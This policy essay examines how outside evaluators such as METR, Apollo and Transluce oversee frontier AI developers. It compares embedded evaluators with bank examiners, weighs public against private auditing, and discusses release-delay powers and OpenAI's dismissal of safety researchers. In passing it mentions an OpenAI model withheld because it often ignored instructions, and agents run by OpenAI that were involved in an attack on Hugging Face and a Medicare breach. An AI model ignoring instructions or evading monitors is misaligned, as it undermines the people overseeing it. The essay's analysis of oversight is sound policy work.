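The critics are right that OpenAI's pilots do not fulfil Altman's commitment. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access, then accepted less in November as a first step. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but agrees that they do not meet the commitment.

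The pilots may still produce useful evidence. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines and test versions of the model that OpenAI saved during training, which it could not do with a released model. But an assessor who sees only agreed records has to know what to ask for, as government agencies do when they request documents from a company. An outsider would learn about problems outside the plan from internal messages and unplanned conversations.

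### How embedded evaluators differ from bank examiners

According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Both work on site, read confidential records and talk to staff, because a company knows its own risks better than outsiders do. METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings, whereas supervisors usually keep a bank's rating secret.

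In other respects METR's position is much weaker than a bank examiner's. METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it, whereas a bank must by law open its records to examiners. It can only publish its concerns, while bank supervisors can enforce their findings. Anthropic could also end METR's access after an unwelcome report, which a bank cannot do to its examiners. Doing so would attract criticism, which gives METR some protection, but less than a law would.

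METR also has far fewer people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If six evaluators each read 50 transcripts per working day and did nothing else, they would cover 1,500 a week, or 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitoring flags. Even if those 1,500 were a random sample and none showed a serious problem, up to about 0.2% of the flagged transcripts, or 200 a week, could still contain one (at 95% confidence).

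A small team can still find problems, even if it cannot show that there are none. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A large team can also miss problems. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 government staff worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but that none were based full time in the office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion that year. Evaluators need access to the parts of a company where the risks are, and this may matter as much as how many evaluators there are.

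### Government supervisors or private auditors

Researchers disagree about whether governments should do this work themselves. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Wills argues for government supervision because supervisors can obtain confidential information and intervene on their own judgement, without waiting for a company to break a fixed rule. This suits a technology that changes faster than legislatures can write rules. But officials who exercise their judgement in private may become deferential to the firms they supervise, as some did at the New York Fed.

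*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a study of auditing in nine industries by Merlin Stein and colleagues, recommends dividing AI audits between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that require access to a model's internal workings, because the risks are high and the information is sensitive. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine a company's governance and security or test a model from the outside.

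In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his colleagues propose a larger role for private auditors, also under public oversight. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These labels would make it harder for a developer to present a brief review as a full audit. For example, Transluce's six weeks with selected tests could not justify the confidence that years of unrestricted access might.

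All three proposals would give outsiders access to confidential evidence, but they disagree mainly over who should handle the most sensitive tests. Evidence from older industries does not clearly favour either side. Private auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them. Government staff avoid that conflict of interest, but senior managers at both the FAA and the FDA have overruled their own experts.

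Random assignment could help even though frontier AI has few qualified evaluators and METR already works at both companies. If a public body assigned one of four organisations to each developer at random every year, an evaluator would have a one-in-four chance of returning to the same developer the next year, however lenient it had been. The public body could pay for this with a levy on developers and carry out the most dangerous tests itself.

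Some proposals would let private bodies write rules as well as check compliance. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set safety goals and license private regulators, which developers would have to hire. Competing regulators might find cheaper and better methods than a government agency would, and could lose their licences if they missed the goals.

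The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has objected to private regulators for AI. A private regulator that companies must hire by law still has the state's power behind it, as a government agency does. It would also depend on a few large developers for most of its income, so it might adopt rules that suited them and burdened their smaller competitors.

A government can license private regulators safely only if it can tell a good one from a lenient one. If the goal is to prevent rare catastrophes, both may have perfect records for years. Developers will also have a commercial reason to choose the lenient one, much as US banks could gain a better rating by switching supervisors.

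### Power to delay a model

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. A developer may act on bad results voluntarily. OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of its Astra model because it often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. A legal power to delay a release matters when the developer wants to go ahead and the regulator disagrees.

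Approval just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. An AI regulator could require 30 days' notice, as the FDA does for human trials, before a developer lets agents based on a new model use the internet without close supervision. The developer could proceed unless the regulator objected within that time, so an understaffed agency would not block everything by default.

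The regulator would still need to explain what evidence it would accept, and AI has few agreed measures of safety. Bank supervision is a less demanding approach. Supervisors do not approve each loan, but they can make a bank correct a weakness before expanding. An AI supervisor could likewise order a developer to repair its monitoring before running more agents, without deciding whether the model was safe in general.

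The European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers are most useful after a model has reached the European market. With a stronger power, regulators could stop models earlier, but an unjustified delay would deprive people of a useful product and might help a less careful competitor in another country.

Regulators do not always use their powers. The FDA could have refused to approve Aduhelm, and the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. An AI agency that had to publish its specialists' dissenting opinions, as the FDA did with Aduhelm, would at least find them harder to ignore quietly.

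### Specialists and secrets

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. If it employed 300 specialists at $500,000 each per year, including equipment and support, this would cost $150 million a year. The industry could afford this, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined.

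Ordinary civil service salaries may be a greater obstacle than the total cost. US bank supervisors largely avoid this problem because they can pay more than most federal agencies, and some charge banks directly for supervision. An AI supervisor could also be allowed to pay more, funded by a levy on developers. Congress would need to set the levy in law to prevent developers from bargaining over the agency's work, as drug companies do over Sentinel.

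Secrecy is a more serious concern. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR by default because evaluators may also work for other developers and could leak it. It says it will generally try to share such information when the stakes justify it. METR's team is also separated from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Government examiners have an advantage because they do not work for rival developers and can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets. But an agency that collected every developer's secrets would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Examiners could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers, as embedded evaluators do.

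### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Examiners also need employees who will talk to them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had publicly discussed the dangers of AI. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

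The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that their dismissal could discourage other employees from speaking up. They later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the four pilots in November, Korbak said that auditors would succeed only if they had an employee's access and were not hired for one specific job.

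OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the three had broken clear policies and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI tolerates good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak's own posts lend this some support. In September he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

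OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, other employees may conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky. But companies need some power to punish leaks, or they will be reluctant to let evaluators in.

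A law could separate the two by naming people with whom employees may always share safety information, much as Congress protected contact between Boeing's unit members and the FAA. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it does not list private evaluators. If it also listed evaluators approved by a public body, employees could speak to them without first judging whether the conversation broke company policy. OpenAI would then also have to drop its rule that Apollo must involve the company before talking to an employee who is not on the approved list.
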